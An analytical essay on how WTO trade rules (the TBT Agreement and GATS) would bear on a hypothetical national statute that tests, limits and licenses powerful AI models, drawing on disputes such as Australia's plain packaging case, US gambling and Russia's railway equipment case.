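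The fullest application so far is *Australia – Tobacco Plain Packaging*. Since December 2012 Australia has required cigarettes to be sold in dull brown packs with the brand name in a standard typeface and no logos. Honduras, the Dominican Republic, Cuba and Indonesia complained. The panel studied research on how smokers respond to packaging, as well as sales and smoking data from after the change. It found that the packs were helping to reduce smoking.

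The complainants said that the loss of their branding was a trade restriction in itself. The panel required evidence of an effect on trade, and found that the policy had reduced cigarette imports by reducing smoking. The complainants proposed four alternatives: a minimum purchase age of 21, higher taxes, better public campaigns, and official approval of each pack design. They failed to show that any of these would be both less restrictive and as effective. The Appellate Body criticised some of the panel's reasoning about the alternatives but upheld the result in June 2020, eight years after Honduras began its case.

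Australia could point to several years of data. A regulator that limits what AI models can do will have no such record, because it is trying to prevent an event that may never have happened. The palm oil cases are more encouraging for that regulator. The EU was concerned that growing crops for fuel pushes food production into forests elsewhere. Nobody can observe that displacement directly, so researchers estimate it with economic models. Malaysia argued that the estimates were too uncertain, but its Article 2.2 claim failed. The agreement requires panels to consider "available scientific and technical information", which is a lower standard than proof.

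If the biological weapons limit failed, the consequences could be extremely grave, which counts in the government's favour. The weak point in the government's case is how much the limit contributes to preventing that harm. Keeping one model off the market achieves little if anyone in the country can download an equally capable one from a foreign website. The government would need to show that it also enforces the limit against such downloads, or that a model supplied ready to use on a server adds to the danger.

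The obvious alternative to a ban is to allow the model with safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, or sales only to vetted customers. This works well for a hosted model, because the developer controls the filters and can cut off a customer. It works less well for the products that the TBT Agreement is most likely to cover, because a buyer who holds the weights can often remove the safeguards, so filters would not protect the public as well as a ban. A sealed device that prevents its owner from copying or retraining the model would be a better candidate for sale with safeguards. The complainant would have its best argument if the regulator refused to consider such a device and banned every model that failed the test with its filters off.

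Complainants lost their Article 2.2 claims in the clove, tuna and plain packaging disputes and in Malaysia's palm oil dispute. Those in the clove, tuna and palm oil disputes won on discrimination. Governments have generally found it harder to explain why they treated similar products differently than why they regulated at all.

### Whether any AI standard is specific enough

Article 2.4 requires governments to use relevant international standards, including those about to be finished, as a basis for their technical regulations. They may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for their aim. Under Article 2.5, a regulation that follows such a standard and pursues one of the aims named in the agreement is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade, though a complainant can rebut this presumption.

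A course unit by the Jean Monnet Program (2006) identifies *EC – Sardines* as the first Appellate Body ruling on the TBT Agreement's substantive duties. An EU regulation reserved the name "preserved sardines" for a species found mainly in European waters. Peru exported a related Pacific species. The standard of the Codex Alimentarius Commission, an international food standards body, allowed sellers to call that fish sardines if they added a qualifier such as "Pacific" to the name. The Appellate Body ruled against the EU, holding that Peru had to prove the standard would serve the EU's aims of informing consumers and ensuring fair competition, and that Peru had done so.

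One question in the course unit is whether the ruling makes Codex standards binding in practice. The ruling puts pressure on governments to follow them, but a government can still choose a higher level of protection than a standard offers and argue that the standard would be ineffective in achieving it.

Many AI standards already exist. Azevedo (2024), in *Navigating the AI Frontier in International Trade Law*, counted 31 published standards and 36 in development at the joint AI committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The International Telecommunication Union had published more than 100. The best known standards mostly deal with how organisations should work. ISO/IEC 42001 sets requirements for a company's AI management system, and ISO/IEC 23894 gives guidance on managing risk. A developer could follow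 both and still release a model that helped people make biological weapons, because neither sets a limit on how much of that help a model may give.

The government therefore has little on which to base the capability limit, and it gets no presumption in its favour. In the plain packaging dispute, Australia relied on World Health Organization guidelines that encouraged countries to consider plain packs, but the panel similarly held that these were not an international standard for plain packaging. General AI standards may still matter for other parts of a statute. If the example statute also required developers to document risks in a format the regulator had invented, a complainant could ask why the regulator had ignored the ISO/IEC documents.

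More specific rules exist outside the international standards bodies, for example in developers' own safety frameworks, but they probably don't count as international standards. In the tuna case, the Appellate Body refused to treat a dolphin-protection agreement's label definition as an international standard, because countries could join the agreement only by invitation. A standard for dangerous capabilities written by a few companies, or by a closed group of governments, would have the same problem. The Appellate Body drew on the "Six Principles" for open and transparent standard-setting, which the WTO's TBT Committee adopted in 2000. Members were still discussing how to apply them in November 2026, according to the WTO's *Director-General praises work of Technical Barriers to Trade Committee at 100th meeting* (2026).

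### The AI Act's prohibitions, and questions in the TBT Committee

Soprana's article examines the AI Act's prohibitions on systems such as those that manipulate vulnerable people or score citizens on their social behaviour. It finds that these prohibitions could conflict with both the TBT Agreement and GATS, because they may restrict market access and discriminate between like AI-powered goods or services. The prohibitions apply to European and foreign systems alike, so a complainant under Article 2.1 of the TBT Agreement would need evidence that they fall mainly on imports and that a permitted European product competes with a banned foreign one. Without that evidence, the complainant would have to rely on Article 2.2 and propose a milder rule that protected people equally well.

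No government has brought such a case, but members have raised objections in the TBT Committee. A government must notify the committee of a draft technical regulation at an early stage if the draft could significantly affect trade and doesn't follow an international standard. Other members can then comment, and can raise a "specific trade concern" at a meeting if the replies don't satisfy them, but the committee can't order a government to change its law. By June 2025 members had notified roughly 500 measures on digital products and raised about 50 concerns.

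The EU notified its draft AI Act in November 2021, and China raised a concern in March 2022. China said the definition of an AI system was too broad and asked the EU to remove market surveillance authorities' power to see source code. The EU answered that its definition followed work at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and that authorities would have to give reasons before seeing any code. China later questioned the Act's testing procedures and penalties. The final Act kept the authorities' power to see source code. China also raised a concern about the EU's draft cybersecurity rules for products with digital elements, which the WTO's *New Specific Trade Concerns* (2023) lists among that year's new cases.

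The EU notified its draft in 2021, before legislators added the chapter on general-purpose models. China's first questions were therefore about a text without the duties most similar to those in the example statute.

A technical regulation can also breach the agreement by taking effect too soon. Governments must normally leave at least six months between publishing a regulation and enforcing it, so that foreign producers can adapt. The United States left only three months before its clove cigarette ban took effect, and lost on that point as well. Six months is a long time in AI development, and a regulator may discover a danger that it needs to address sooner. For urgent problems of safety, health or national security, the agreement lets governments shorten the interval and skip the usual advance notice. They must then notify the measure immediately after adopting it and explain the urgency.

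## Mandatory evaluation as a testing procedure under trade law

The example statute's first requirement is that the national AI institute test every powerful model before release, with access to the weights. The TBT Agreement has separate rules for this kind of procedure, which it calls conformity assessment. The term covers testing, inspection or certification that shows whether a product meets a requirement. A government could therefore successfully defend its limit on help with biological weapons and still lose a dispute over how it tests for that help. Like the rules on technical regulations, these rules apply only to models supplied as goods, such as a model installed on a server.

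Article 5 contains two main duties. Under Article 5.1.1, the importing country must give foreign suppliers access to the assessment on conditions no less favourable than those it gives, "in a comparable situation", to suppliers of like domestic products or like products from any other country. Access means the right to an assessment under the procedure's own rules, including a visit to the supplier's site if the rules provide for one. Under Article 5.1.2, the procedure must be no stricter than necessary to give the importing country "adequate confidence" that products meet its requirements, taking account of the risks that non-compliant products would create.

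A technical regulation can pursue many aims, but the only purpose of a test is to find out whether the product complies. The institute therefore has to justify a burdensome test by showing that the burden makes the result more reliable. The danger of biological weapons isn't enough on its own, but it does strengthen the case, because a government may demand more confidence when a wrong result could be catastrophic.

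### Russia's refusal to certify Ukrainian railway equipment

The main dispute on these duties concerned railway equipment. The Moscow Times (2018) reported that this was Ukraine's most valuable export to Russia in 2011, worth $3.2 billion. By Ukraine's figures, these exports fell from $1.7 billion in 2013 to $110 million in 2015. The WTO Appellate Body's report, *Russia – Measures Affecting the Importation of Railway Equipment and Parts Thereof* (2020), explains what happened between 2013 and 2015.

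Russian rules required yearly inspections at the factories of certified producers. From April 2014, soon after Russia annexed Crimea and as fighting spread in eastern Ukraine, Russia's railway certification body said it could not carry out these inspections. It issued 14 instructions suspending 73 certificates held by five Ukrainian producers, and turned away applications for new certificates. Russia also refused to recognise certificates that some Ukrainian suppliers had from other members of its customs union. Ukraine complained to the WTO in 2015.

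In its July 2018 report, the panel agreed that Ukrainian suppliers had worse access to inspections than Russian and European ones. But it found that their situation was not comparable, because Russian inspectors could have been in danger in Ukraine. It weighed the suppliers' interests against the inspectors' safety and decided that the certification body had stayed within its "margin of discretion".

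Ukraine argued that suspending the certificates was stricter than necessary and proposed four alternatives. It said Russia could have talked to the producers, who had offered to arrange private security; asked the authorities of Belarus or Kazakhstan to inspect the factories; accredited non-Russian inspectors; or carried out inspections off site. The panel found that Ukraine had not shown any of these to be reasonably available.

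In February 2020 the WTO Appellate Body, which had heard the appeal before it ran out of members, reversed the panel on both duties. It held that a danger across a whole country can make situations incomparable, but only if it affects the particular suppliers. The panel had relied mostly on evidence about Ukraine in general. One United Nations report described the armed conflict as confined to Donbas and Crimea, and none of the five producers was in either region. The Appellate Body also rejected the balancing exercise and the margin of discretion, because whether two situations are comparable depends on objective evidence and not on whether the certification body's caution was reasonable.

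The Appellate Body disagreed with the panel about only one of the four alternatives, off-site inspection. Russian rules already allowed it if the last inspection had found no defects and no customer had complained. The panel had expected Ukraine to prove that each product met both conditions. According to the Appellate Body, Ukraine only had to show that the option was realistic, and Russia then had to show why it would not have worked. The other three alternatives failed because they were too uncertain or vague. Talks might have failed, for example, and Ukraine argued for foreign inspectors on the ground that no Russian rule excluded them.

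Ukraine won only in part. The Appellate Body could not decide whether the suspensions breached the duty of equal access, because the panel had made too few findings about the five producers' own situations. It also could not decide whether they breached the duty on strictness, because the panel had not examined whether off-site inspection would have been less strict and equally effective. It upheld the finding that Ukraine had not proved a coordinated plan to keep Ukrainian equipment out. Russia lost on narrower points. It had breached Article 5.2.2 in 13 of the 14 instructions by failing to give applicants results precise and complete enough to let them correct any problem. It had also breached both national treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment under GATT by refusing to recognise the other certificates because the equipment came from outside the customs union.

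An AI institute that refused to test models from a particular country would need evidence about each developer it turned away. Danger to its staff would be a poor reason, since the institute can usually run a model in its own country or access it over a network. A better reason would be that a developer had previously submitted one model for testing and sold a different one, because the institute might then be unable to trust the result.

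### Speed, confidential information and the place of testing

Under Article 5.2 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*, a government must also complete assessments as quickly as possible and may not put foreign applicants behind domestic ones. It must publish its normal processing time or tell applicants how long to expect. Fees for foreign products must be equitable compared with those for domestic ones. These duties matter more for AI than for trains, because a six-month wait could use up much of the time before a newer model replaces the one being tested.

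The location of the test must not cause applicants "unnecessary inconvenience". If an institute required a developer's staff to bring the model's weights to its building on drives, it would have to explain why a secure connection would not be enough. It might have a good reason, such as the risk that someone could intercept the weights if they were sent over a network.

Article 5.2.3 limits the information a government can demand to what it needs to assess the product and set the fee. Article 5.2.4 requires it to keep that information as confidential as it would for domestic products, and confidential enough to protect legitimate commercial interests. If the institute stored all developers' weights on a poorly protected server, a foreign developer's government could therefore complain even though domestic developers faced the same risk.

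The EU's AI Act also gives some assessors access to models. 고, an official in South Korea's trade ministry writing in a personal capacity, examines the Act's procedure for assessing high-risk systems. Most providers of stand-alone high-risk systems assess their own systems. A provider of a biometric system that hasn't fully applied the EU's own standards must go to an independent "notified body", which gets the training data and, if necessary, the trained model and its parameters. 고 argues that this access could conflict with the duty of confidentiality, because AI companies depend heavily on trade secrets. It could also be stricter than necessary, since even with the parameters, an assessor can rarely tell why a model reached a decision.

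That second argument is weaker for tests of dangerous capabilities, because evaluators use the weights differently in those tests. With the weights, they can switch off the model's safeguards, or train it further on a dangerous task to see how much help a determined user could get from it. If they can only send the model questions, they may mistake a refusal for an inability.

Evaluators don't necessarily need their own copy of the weights for this. The developer could let them run and retrain the model on its servers, and the exporter's government would propose that as the less strict alternative. The institute might object that the developer could watch the tests and prepare its next model for them. Switching off the logs would prevent much of this, and the European Commission can already require it. If such access works, the institute will find it hard to defend routinely demanding a copy.

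The developer's case for secrecy is weaker if it sells servers from which buyers can extract the weights, because the institute would learn nothing that a customer couldn't. Its case is stronger if the device is sealed. Some newer trade treaties go further than the TBT Agreement by restricting demands for source code, which may also affect access to models.

### Tests without a pass mark

A conformity assessment procedure is one that a government uses, "directly or indirectly", to determine whether a product meets the requirements of a technical regulation or standard. Many AI evaluations don't check a model against any such requirement, so the model can't fail. Testers explore what a new model can do, including things that nobody has thought to prohibit, and then write a report.

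If the example statute required only a report, the government could argue that Articles 5 and 6 don't apply, because the model has nothing to conform to. The duty to submit a model for testing isn't obviously a technical regulation either, because it describes no product characteristic. The complainant would then have to rely on GATT. Its national treatment rule doesn't require a measure to be necessary, so an even-handed test would be hard to attack unless the government made the test a condition of importing the server. Oddly, a vague testing regime could therefore face weaker rules than a precise one.

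This argument fails once a bad report has consequences. The example statute also requires a licence. If the regulator refuses one because of the institute's findings, it is applying a requirement, even if an unwritten one. A panel would probably treat the evaluation as an indirect way of checking that requirement. The government would then have to show that its tests are no stricter than necessary to establish compliance with a rule it has never stated. It would also struggle to tell the developer what to correct, and Russia lost on 13 of its 14 instructions because it had not done so.

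A pass mark has to be clear enough to test against. The AI Act requires the data behind high-risk systems to be error-free and complete "to the best extent possible", so the assessor has to decide how many errors are too many. 고 argues that checking this for huge datasets may be unrealistic, so the requirement could go beyond what is needed for adequate confidence. The 2021 draft required error-free and complete data without the qualification "to the best extent possible", and China objected to it in the TBT Committee in 2022. Both complaints are about the requirement itself, though, and belong under the necessity test for technical regulations.

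고 also doubts that governments can publish detailed criteria in advance for systems that keep changing. The agreement's rules on advance notice of new assessment procedures largely match those for technical regulations, and 고 suggests that the same six-month interval should apply. But a government can publish its limit and general method without the test questions, which it needs to keep secret so that developers can't train their models on the answers.

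The government could use pass-or-fail tests for the dangers it has defined and exploratory tests to look for others. It would not refuse a licence based on exploratory results alone. If those results were alarming, it could adopt a new limit under the agreement's procedures for urgent problems.

### Models that change after approval

고's objection that AI lacks the static features of ordinary goods also applies to testing, because an AI system may keep learning after an assessor has approved it. The AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". It exempts changes that the provider planned in advance and the first assessment covered, but 고 doubts that providers can predict how a learning system will develop. The EU can't have adequate confidence in the system if it reassesses too rarely, but reassessing after every minor update makes the procedure stricter than necessary.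 고 concludes that the agreement needs a fundamental rethink.

Article 5.2.7 already covers products that change after approval, and limits the new assessment to what is needed to establish whether the product still complies. The weights of powerful models also usually stay the same until the developer releases a new version, so the institute can test one version at a time.

The number of model versions is a practical problem. Suppose a full evaluation takes 30 working days, and a developer releases one new model and eight updates in a year. Fully testing all nine would take 270 working days, more than most people work in a year. If the institute fully tested only the new model and one major update, and gave the other seven a two-day check each, the total would be 74 days. An exporter's government would propose something like this as the less strict alternative.

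The institute then has to decide which updates are major. The amount of extra training is a poor guide, because a short round of training can remove a model's safeguards. Connecting the model to new tools can also make it more capable without changing its weights. The institute would do better to run the two-day check on the tasks closest to the legal limit, and repeat the full evaluation if the score rises by more than chance would explain. Article 5.3 allows reasonable spot checks within the country, so the institute can retest a model on sale without waiting for the developer to report a change.

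### A domestic developer that knows the testers

Suppose the domestic developer now trains a model above the threshold. Its staff may have studied with the institute's testers, worked at the institute, or helped design the tests. These ties would not appear in the statute, but Article 5.1.1 covers how a government applies a procedure as well as how it writes one.

Friendship between engineers isn't itself a breach, so a complainant would look for a practical advantage, such as a domestic developer getting an informal trial of the tests three months before it applies. Access is unequal if the domestic developer can find and fix its problems early while foreign developers learn of theirs only when they fail. Emails and application dates would be useful evidence, though a foreign government may have trouble getting them.

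The institute might reply that the domestic developer's staff can see test questions about pathogens because they have security clearances. The concern is reasonable, and under Article 10.8 no government has to provide information if it considers the disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. But the clearances don't make the developers' situations incomparable. The WTO Appellate Body looked for differences that affect access to the assessment or the government's ability to establish compliance, and the institute can test a foreign model without showing anyone the questions. It could avoid the dispute by giving no developer an early look, or by offering all of them the same practice test on harmless material.

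### Duplicate testing

A developer that sells in ten countries could face ten evaluations of the same model. Article 6.1 addresses this by requiring governments to accept the results of other members' procedures "whenever possible", even if those procedures differ from their own. The importing government must be satisfied that the foreign procedure gives equivalent assurance. It may first want to consult the other government about the testing body's competence, and accreditation under international guides counts as evidence of that competence.

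The exporter has a stronger case against repeat testing for AI than for most products, because every copy of a model's weights is identical, while brakes of the same design can vary between factories. If a British institute has measured how much a model helps with designing a pathogen, the result will be the same in Korea. Ten six-week tests, run one after another, would delay the last launch by more than a year. Running them at the same time would avoid that delay, but if each institute insists on its own copy of the weights, there are ten more places from which someone could steal them. A country that wants to prevent misuse has good reason to avoid that risk.

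The regulator's best reply is that AI testing is still too unreliable to rely on one result. If a single evaluation misses a dangerous model 20 percent of the time, two independent evaluations would both miss it only 4 percent of the time. The regulator can add that the foreign institute may have used a different limit, tested an earlier version, or been lenient with a developer from its own country. The regulator may also need to test the model in the local language, in which safeguards might not work as well.

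A second test adds much less than the calculation suggests if both institutes use the same tasks and methods, because they will tend to miss the same dangers. A regulator that wants to repeat a foreign evaluation should therefore be able to say what its own tests can find that the foreign ones can't.

The text of Article 6.1 favors the regulator, because the duty to accept foreign results depends on whether the importing government is satisfied. Governments don't yet have agreed methods for measuring dangerous capabilities, and a regulator can reasonably say that it cannot judge equivalence without them. Its case would be weaker if it refused to read the foreign report at all, because a panel would probably expect it to consider the report and explain which results it did not accept. The regulator could then rely on the foreign results for biology and repeat only the tests in the local language.

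The exporter can also use duplicate testing to argue that the evaluation is too strict under Article 5.1.2. In the railway dispute, Ukraine failed when it suggested that Russia ask other countries to carry out inspections, because those countries might have refused. A foreign evaluation that already exists is a more certain alternative. The exporter could also propose that the institute accept the developer's own tests, pointing out that the AI Act lets providers evaluate their own general-purpose models. But the government could argue that self-assessment gives it less confidence because a developer has an interest in passing.

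Governments can also decide who may do the testing. The AI Act generally requires notified bodies, the outside assessors it relies on, to be set up under the law of an EU country. An American provider that needs an outside assessor must normally use a European one, unless the EU has an agreement with the United States that covers the work. The TBT Agreement encourages governments to admit foreign testing bodies and to negotiate mutual recognition, but doesn't require either.

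Once a government accepts foreign results, it can't freely choose whose products benefit. Russia recognised certificates issued by its customs union partners for equipment made inside the union but not for Ukrainian equipment, and the panel found this discriminatory. If the example country accepted a British institute's evaluation of a British model, it would need a good reason to reject the same institute's evaluation of a Chinese one.

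## Licensing and the commitments countries made on services

Most developers of powerful models sell hosted access, so a challenge to the example statute's licence will usually fall under GATS, the services agreement. Whether the challenge succeeds depends mainly on what the country promised in its schedule of commitments.

### How to read a schedule

A schedule of commitments is a table with a row for each service sector and two main columns, market access and national treatment. In each column, the member states what it promises for each of the four modes of supply. "None" means the member keeps no limits, which is the fullest promise it can make. "Unbound" means it promises nothing. Any other text describes a limit the member reserves the right to keep. The member also promises nothing in sectors missing from the table.

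The European Union's *Schedule of Specific Commitments* (2019) covers 25 countries, including the United Kingdom, which has since left. For data processing, listed under "Computer and Related Services", the entry for market access and national treatment is "None", meaning no limitations, on cross-border supply, customers travelling abroad and local subsidiaries (modes 1, 2 and 3). Malta is the exception, having made no commitment on these modes. But two countries added reservations on market access. Latvia protected its telephone company until 2003, and Slovakia reserved the right to require a licence from foreign companies that set up there to process data online.

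The other countries can still require licences. In its later trade agreement with Andean countries, the European Union stated that licensing requirements apply even if a schedule omits them, provided they don't limit market access or national treatment. The main question in a GATS case is whether a licence limits either one.

Suppose the country with the example statute made the same promise as most EU members by entering "None" in both columns for modes 1 to 3.

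### Computing, health or finance

A country's trading partners first have to show that a hosted AI model is data processing. Most WTO members wrote their schedules of commitments from a 1991 list of about 160 service categories, which relies on a United Nations product classification of the same year. That classification's heading for data processing includes processing customers' data and renting out computer time. A hosted model fits this heading quite well, because the customer sends in text, the developer's computers calculate a response, and the customer usually pays by volume.

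The regulating government could answer that the customer is buying something other than a computer service. A footnote in the EU's schedule distinguishes a computer service, such as hosting an application, from a service it makes possible, such as accounting, medical care or education.

The outcome of a case can depend on which row of a country's schedule of commitments covers the AI service. Most EU countries made no commitments on cross-border supply by nurses and physiotherapists, and the EU made none on audiovisual services. A foreign app that prescribes exercises for a bad knee, or a model that makes films to order, might therefore have no protection, although both run on the same kind of computers as a chatbot. In finance, a GATS annex lets governments take measures for "prudential reasons", such as protecting investors, so a regulator has more freedom over an AI investment adviser.

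A general-purpose model is harder to move into another sector. The same chatbot may draft a contract, correct code and explain a blood test, and its developer charges the same rate for all three. The closest precedent is *China – Electronic Payment Services* (2012), about the networks that process card payments. China argued that clearing and settlement, part of what these networks do, belonged to a financial category that it had not opened. The panel treated the network's functions as one integrated service, because a card payment needs all of them, and placed the whole service under China's commitment on payment services. By that reasoning, a panel would probably classify a general-purpose model by what the developer sells rather than by the subject of each question. A developer that sells a separate product for diagnosis, with its own price and medical claims, would find it harder to call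 that product data processing.

A complaining country can also argue that a service falls under several sectors at once. When the first Trump administration moved to bar downloads of TikTok and WeChat in 2020, China argued that American commitments covered the two apps under five headings, including advertising and telecommunications, according to *Data-Driven Platform as Service*. China never asked a WTO panel to decide. The European Communities once proposed a common understanding of what the computer services category covers, but WTO members as a whole never adopted it.

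### Antigua's case against the American gambling laws

Where a country has fully opened a service sector, Article XVI of GATS forbids six kinds of limit on market access. Four limit quantity: the number of suppliers, the value of their business, the number of operations or amount of output, and the number of staff. The other two restrict a supplier's legal form and the share of it that foreigners may own. The list does not include conditions on quality. A limit on the list is forbidden whether or not it discriminates against foreign suppliers, so a cap on the number of suppliers is unlawful even if domestic firms compete for the same places.

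*US – Gambling* is the leading case on Article XVI. Antigua and Barbuda, a Caribbean country, had built an online betting industry that depended on American customers. In March 2003 it complained about federal and state laws that stopped foreign companies from taking bets remotely. By the end of the appeal, three federal laws remained at issue: the Wire Act, the Travel Act and the Illegal Gambling Business Act. None of them mentions a quota or distinguishes foreign bookmakers from American ones.

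The United States said it had never opened its gambling market. In its schedule, it had promised full access for "other recreational services (except sporting)", and it argued that "sporting" included gambling. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected this argument in *United States – Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services* (2005). The United States had followed the 1991 list when it drafted its schedule, and the matching UN classification puts gambling under other recreational services. Other members could therefore expect the American entry to have the same meaning. A government that opened data processing in 1994 without thinking of AI would have as little success arguing that it never meant to include AI.

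The United States then pointed out that Article XVI refers to limits "in the form of numerical quotas", and that its laws contained no numbers. The Appellate Body replied that zero is a quantity, so a ban on remote supply amounts to a quota of zero. The American reading would have allowed a member that had promised full access to ban all suppliers but not to limit the market to ten.

Irwin and Weiler (2008) agree with this interpretation of Article XVI but criticise the reasoning for relying too heavily on the text. They note that to challenge a similar measure on goods, a complainant would have had to prove discrimination. GATS can therefore be stricter than the goods rules in a sector that a country has fully opened, although it is weaker elsewhere.

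The United States also relied on the GATS exception for measures necessary to protect public morals or maintain public order. It cited organised crime, money laundering, fraud and underage gambling, and the Appellate Body accepted that the three laws were necessary. But a government that uses an exception must also show that it doesn't apply the measure in an arbitrarily discriminatory way. The defence failed on this requirement because of a fourth statute, the Interstate Horseracing Act, which appeared to let American companies take bets on horse races by telephone or internet across state lines, where the states concerned allowed it. The United States argued that this civil statute could not repeal criminal laws without saying so. The Appellate Body did not decide what the Act permitted, but found that the United States had not met its burden of proving that the ban also bound domestic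 companies.

Antigua had also named four American companies that took remote bets. The panel had evidence of a pending prosecution against only one of them, while an American court had convicted an Antiguan operator. The Appellate Body held that five cases were too few to show discriminatory enforcement. An AI regulator that prosecutes a foreign developer first is therefore fairly unlikely to be found discriminatory for that alone. An overlooked law that lets, say, domestic universities offer powerful models without a licence is a greater risk.

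The United States had until April 2006 to comply, but a panel found in March 2007 that it had not done so, according to the timeline in *Measures Affecting the Cross-Border Supply of Gambling and Betting Services*, from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR). Antigua asked to retaliate by $3.4 billion a year. The arbitrators allowed $21 million, largely because they assumed that the United States could have complied by opening only remote betting on horses. Antigua is too small to hurt the United States by restricting trade, so the arbitrators let it suspend American intellectual property rights instead.

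The WTO gave its final authorisation in January 2013. Infojustice reported that, according to Antigua's lawyer, American negotiators had been in touch more in two weeks than in the previous ten years. But Antigua had still not used the authorisation in June 2014, according to IP-Watch's *Bark But No Bite* (2014). The dispute was still unsettled in January 2025, and the Jamaica Observer's *Antigua believes another generation will be needed to settle WTO dispute* (2025) reported that Antigua thought a settlement might take "another generation".

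Article XXI of GATS lets a member withdraw a commitment if it negotiates compensation with the members affected. The United States also began to withdraw its commitment on gambling in 2007, and it agreed compensation in other service sectors with the EU, Canada and Japan. The example country could do the same for data processing, but that sector is worth far more to its trading partners. It would owe less compensation if it withdrew only the part of the commitment that covers models above its threshold.

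### A licence, a cap and a ban

Suppose twelve developers want to offer powerful models in the example country. The regulator could control entry in several ways.

| Rule | What happens to the twelve | Result under Article XVI |
|---|---|---|
| A licence for every developer that meets the standard | Five meet it and get licences | Probably lawful |
| At most five licences | All meet the standard, but seven get nothing | Breach: limits the number of suppliers |
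| A licence only if the market needs another supplier | The regulator decides how many to admit | Breach: an "economic needs test" |
| A cap on the total number of queries answered each day | All may enter but must share the total | Breach: limits output |
| A ban on all powerful models | None may enter | Breach: a quota of zero |

The first two rules leave five developers on the market, but only the cap is a breach. A sixth developer can enter under the open licence by improving its model, while under the cap it has to wait for a competitor to leave.

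A footnote to Article XVI exempts limits on inputs from the rule against output limits. A cap on the computing power that developers use might therefore be lawful where a cap on queries is not.

A standard that nobody meets is harder to classify as a limit on quantity or a condition on quality. Suppose the regulator demands proof that a model could never help a criminal, and all twelve developers fail. The complainant would say the number of suppliers is zero, as in the gambling case. The government would answer that every licence keeps out those who don't qualify. If each refusal counted as a quota of zero under Article XVI, the separate GATS rules on licensing would have little left to cover. The Appellate Body expressly declined to draw a general line between the two categories. The government's answer is convincing if a developer could realistically meet the standard, and the best evidence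 of that would be a developer that had already met it.

A ban on only one kind of AI service can still breach a country's commitments, because the gambling panel held that a full commitment covers every service in the sector. The United States did not appeal that finding. It adds to Soprana's concern about the practices that the EU's AI Act prohibits. If a service that scores citizens on their behaviour counts as data processing, most EU countries have promised full access for it. The EU would then need an exception, even though European companies face the same prohibition.

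A government might regulate users instead of suppliers. The gambling panel found that state laws against placing bets, unlike laws against taking them, did not limit suppliers. The Appellate Body left this point open, setting aside the panel's findings on state laws because Antigua had not made out its case against them. A law that fined businesses for using unlicensed models might therefore fall outside Article XVI, though national treatment would still apply.

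### Equal treatment for foreign suppliers

Article XVII contains the GATS version of national treatment. As with goods, identical rules for everyone can breach it.

In the card-payment dispute, the United States challenged Chinese rules that favored China UnionPay, a Chinese network that dominated card payments in the local currency. The rules required every bank card issued for those payments to carry UnionPay's logo and work on its network, and every payment terminal to accept its cards. Banks and shops could still deal with other networks, and the panel rejected the American claim that UnionPay had a general monopoly. But the rules guaranteed UnionPay a place on every card and terminal, while Visa and Mastercard would have had to persuade each bank. The panel found that this breached China's national treatment commitments. It found a market access breach only for some payments involving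 Hong Kong and Macao, which the rules reserved for UnionPay. China did not appeal, but no American network processed domestic payments there until 2020.

An AI licence would have a similar effect if it required every product to include a safety filter made by the domestic developer. Foreign developers could still sell their models, but each sale would bring business to a competitor. The regulator could avoid this by specifying what a filter must block and letting developers choose or build their own.

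For most cross-border payment services, China had promised national treatment but no market access, and the panel also had to decide what that combination meant. It concluded that China could keep any of the six kinds of limit in Article XVI, even a discriminatory one, but had to treat foreign suppliers equally in other respects. A country with the same entry for data processing could shut out foreign models altogether, but if it admitted them, it could not charge their developers a higher licence fee than domestic developers.

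### Which suppliers are "like" each other

National treatment and most-favoured-nation treatment both require comparing like services and suppliers. The main ruling is *Argentina – Financial Services* (2016). Argentina applied stricter tax and financial rules to suppliers from countries that didn't exchange tax information with it, and Panama complained. The panel presumed likeness because the treatment depended on where a supplier came from. The Appellate Body held that a panel may presume likeness only if a measure distinguishes by origin alone. Argentina classified countries by what they did about sharing tax information, so Panama had to show that the suppliers competed. The panel had made no such finding, and Panama's discrimination claims failed.

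The example statute's country exclusion resembles Argentina's list because it depends on how well each country oversees its developers. An excluded country therefore could not rely on the presumption and would have to show that customers switch between its models and others. For popular chatbots, sales figures would probably be enough. The evidence might be weaker for models sold to banks or hospitals if those customers already refuse to buy from developers whose home countries don't oversee them.

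The Appellate Body also ruled that, under GATS, a regulator's reasons don't count when a panel decides whether treatment is less favourable. GATS therefore has no equivalent of the TBT Agreement's "legitimate regulatory distinction", and the government has to justify its measure under an exception. As a result, a compute threshold set just above the domestic model's compute would be harder to defend for hosted models than for servers with models installed.

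### How a regulator must run its licence

GATS has no general rule against licences that are stricter than necessary. In sectors a country has opened, Article VI requires its government to apply its rules reasonably, objectively and impartially, and to tell applicants the result within a reasonable time. Antigua also brought claims under these provisions and lost them.

Article VI:5 does contain a narrow necessity test. A licensing requirement may not undermine a commitment by being "more burdensome than necessary to ensure the quality of the service". The complainant also has to show that nobody could reasonably have expected the requirement when the country made its commitment. This might be easy to show, since few people in 1994 expected governments to license data processing on safety grounds. Slovakia's entry is some evidence that a licence could have been expected, because one government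 had already thought of requiring one for processing data online.

The word "quality" is harder to interpret. A model that helps a customer design a pathogen may be serving that customer very well. A complainant could therefore argue that a licence meant to protect the public does nothing for quality and so fails the test. The government would reply that quality includes safety for other people, as it does when a city licenses taxi drivers. The government's reading is more sensible, but no panel has settled the question.

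In December 2021, 67 WTO members agreed on more detailed rules in a reference paper on domestic regulation. Bertola (2025), in *The WTO Disciplines on Services Domestic Regulation*, counts 72 current participants, which account for 92.5 percent of world trade in services. The rules bind a participant only once it has added them to its own schedule. They took effect for a first group in February 2024, and for Canada that May, according to Global Affairs Canada's *World Trade Organisation Joint Statement Initiative on Services Domestic Regulation*. The New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *WTO plurilateral Joint Initiative on Services Domestic Regulation* gives the number of members bound as 49, though that figure may be out of date. A member that has accepted the rules must apply them to suppliers from every WTO member, but only in the sectors it has opened.

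WTO Plurilaterals' *Services Domestic Regulation* lists and explains the rules, which are mostly about procedure. A regulator must tell applicants roughly how long a decision will take, explain a refusal and let them apply again. It must charge reasonable fees and decide independently of any supplier, so it could not let the domestic developer's staff vote on a rival's application. It should also avoid sending applicants to more than one authority. The example statute sends them to both the national institute and the regulator, but a single application shared by both would solve this. Several of the duties apply only as far as practicable.

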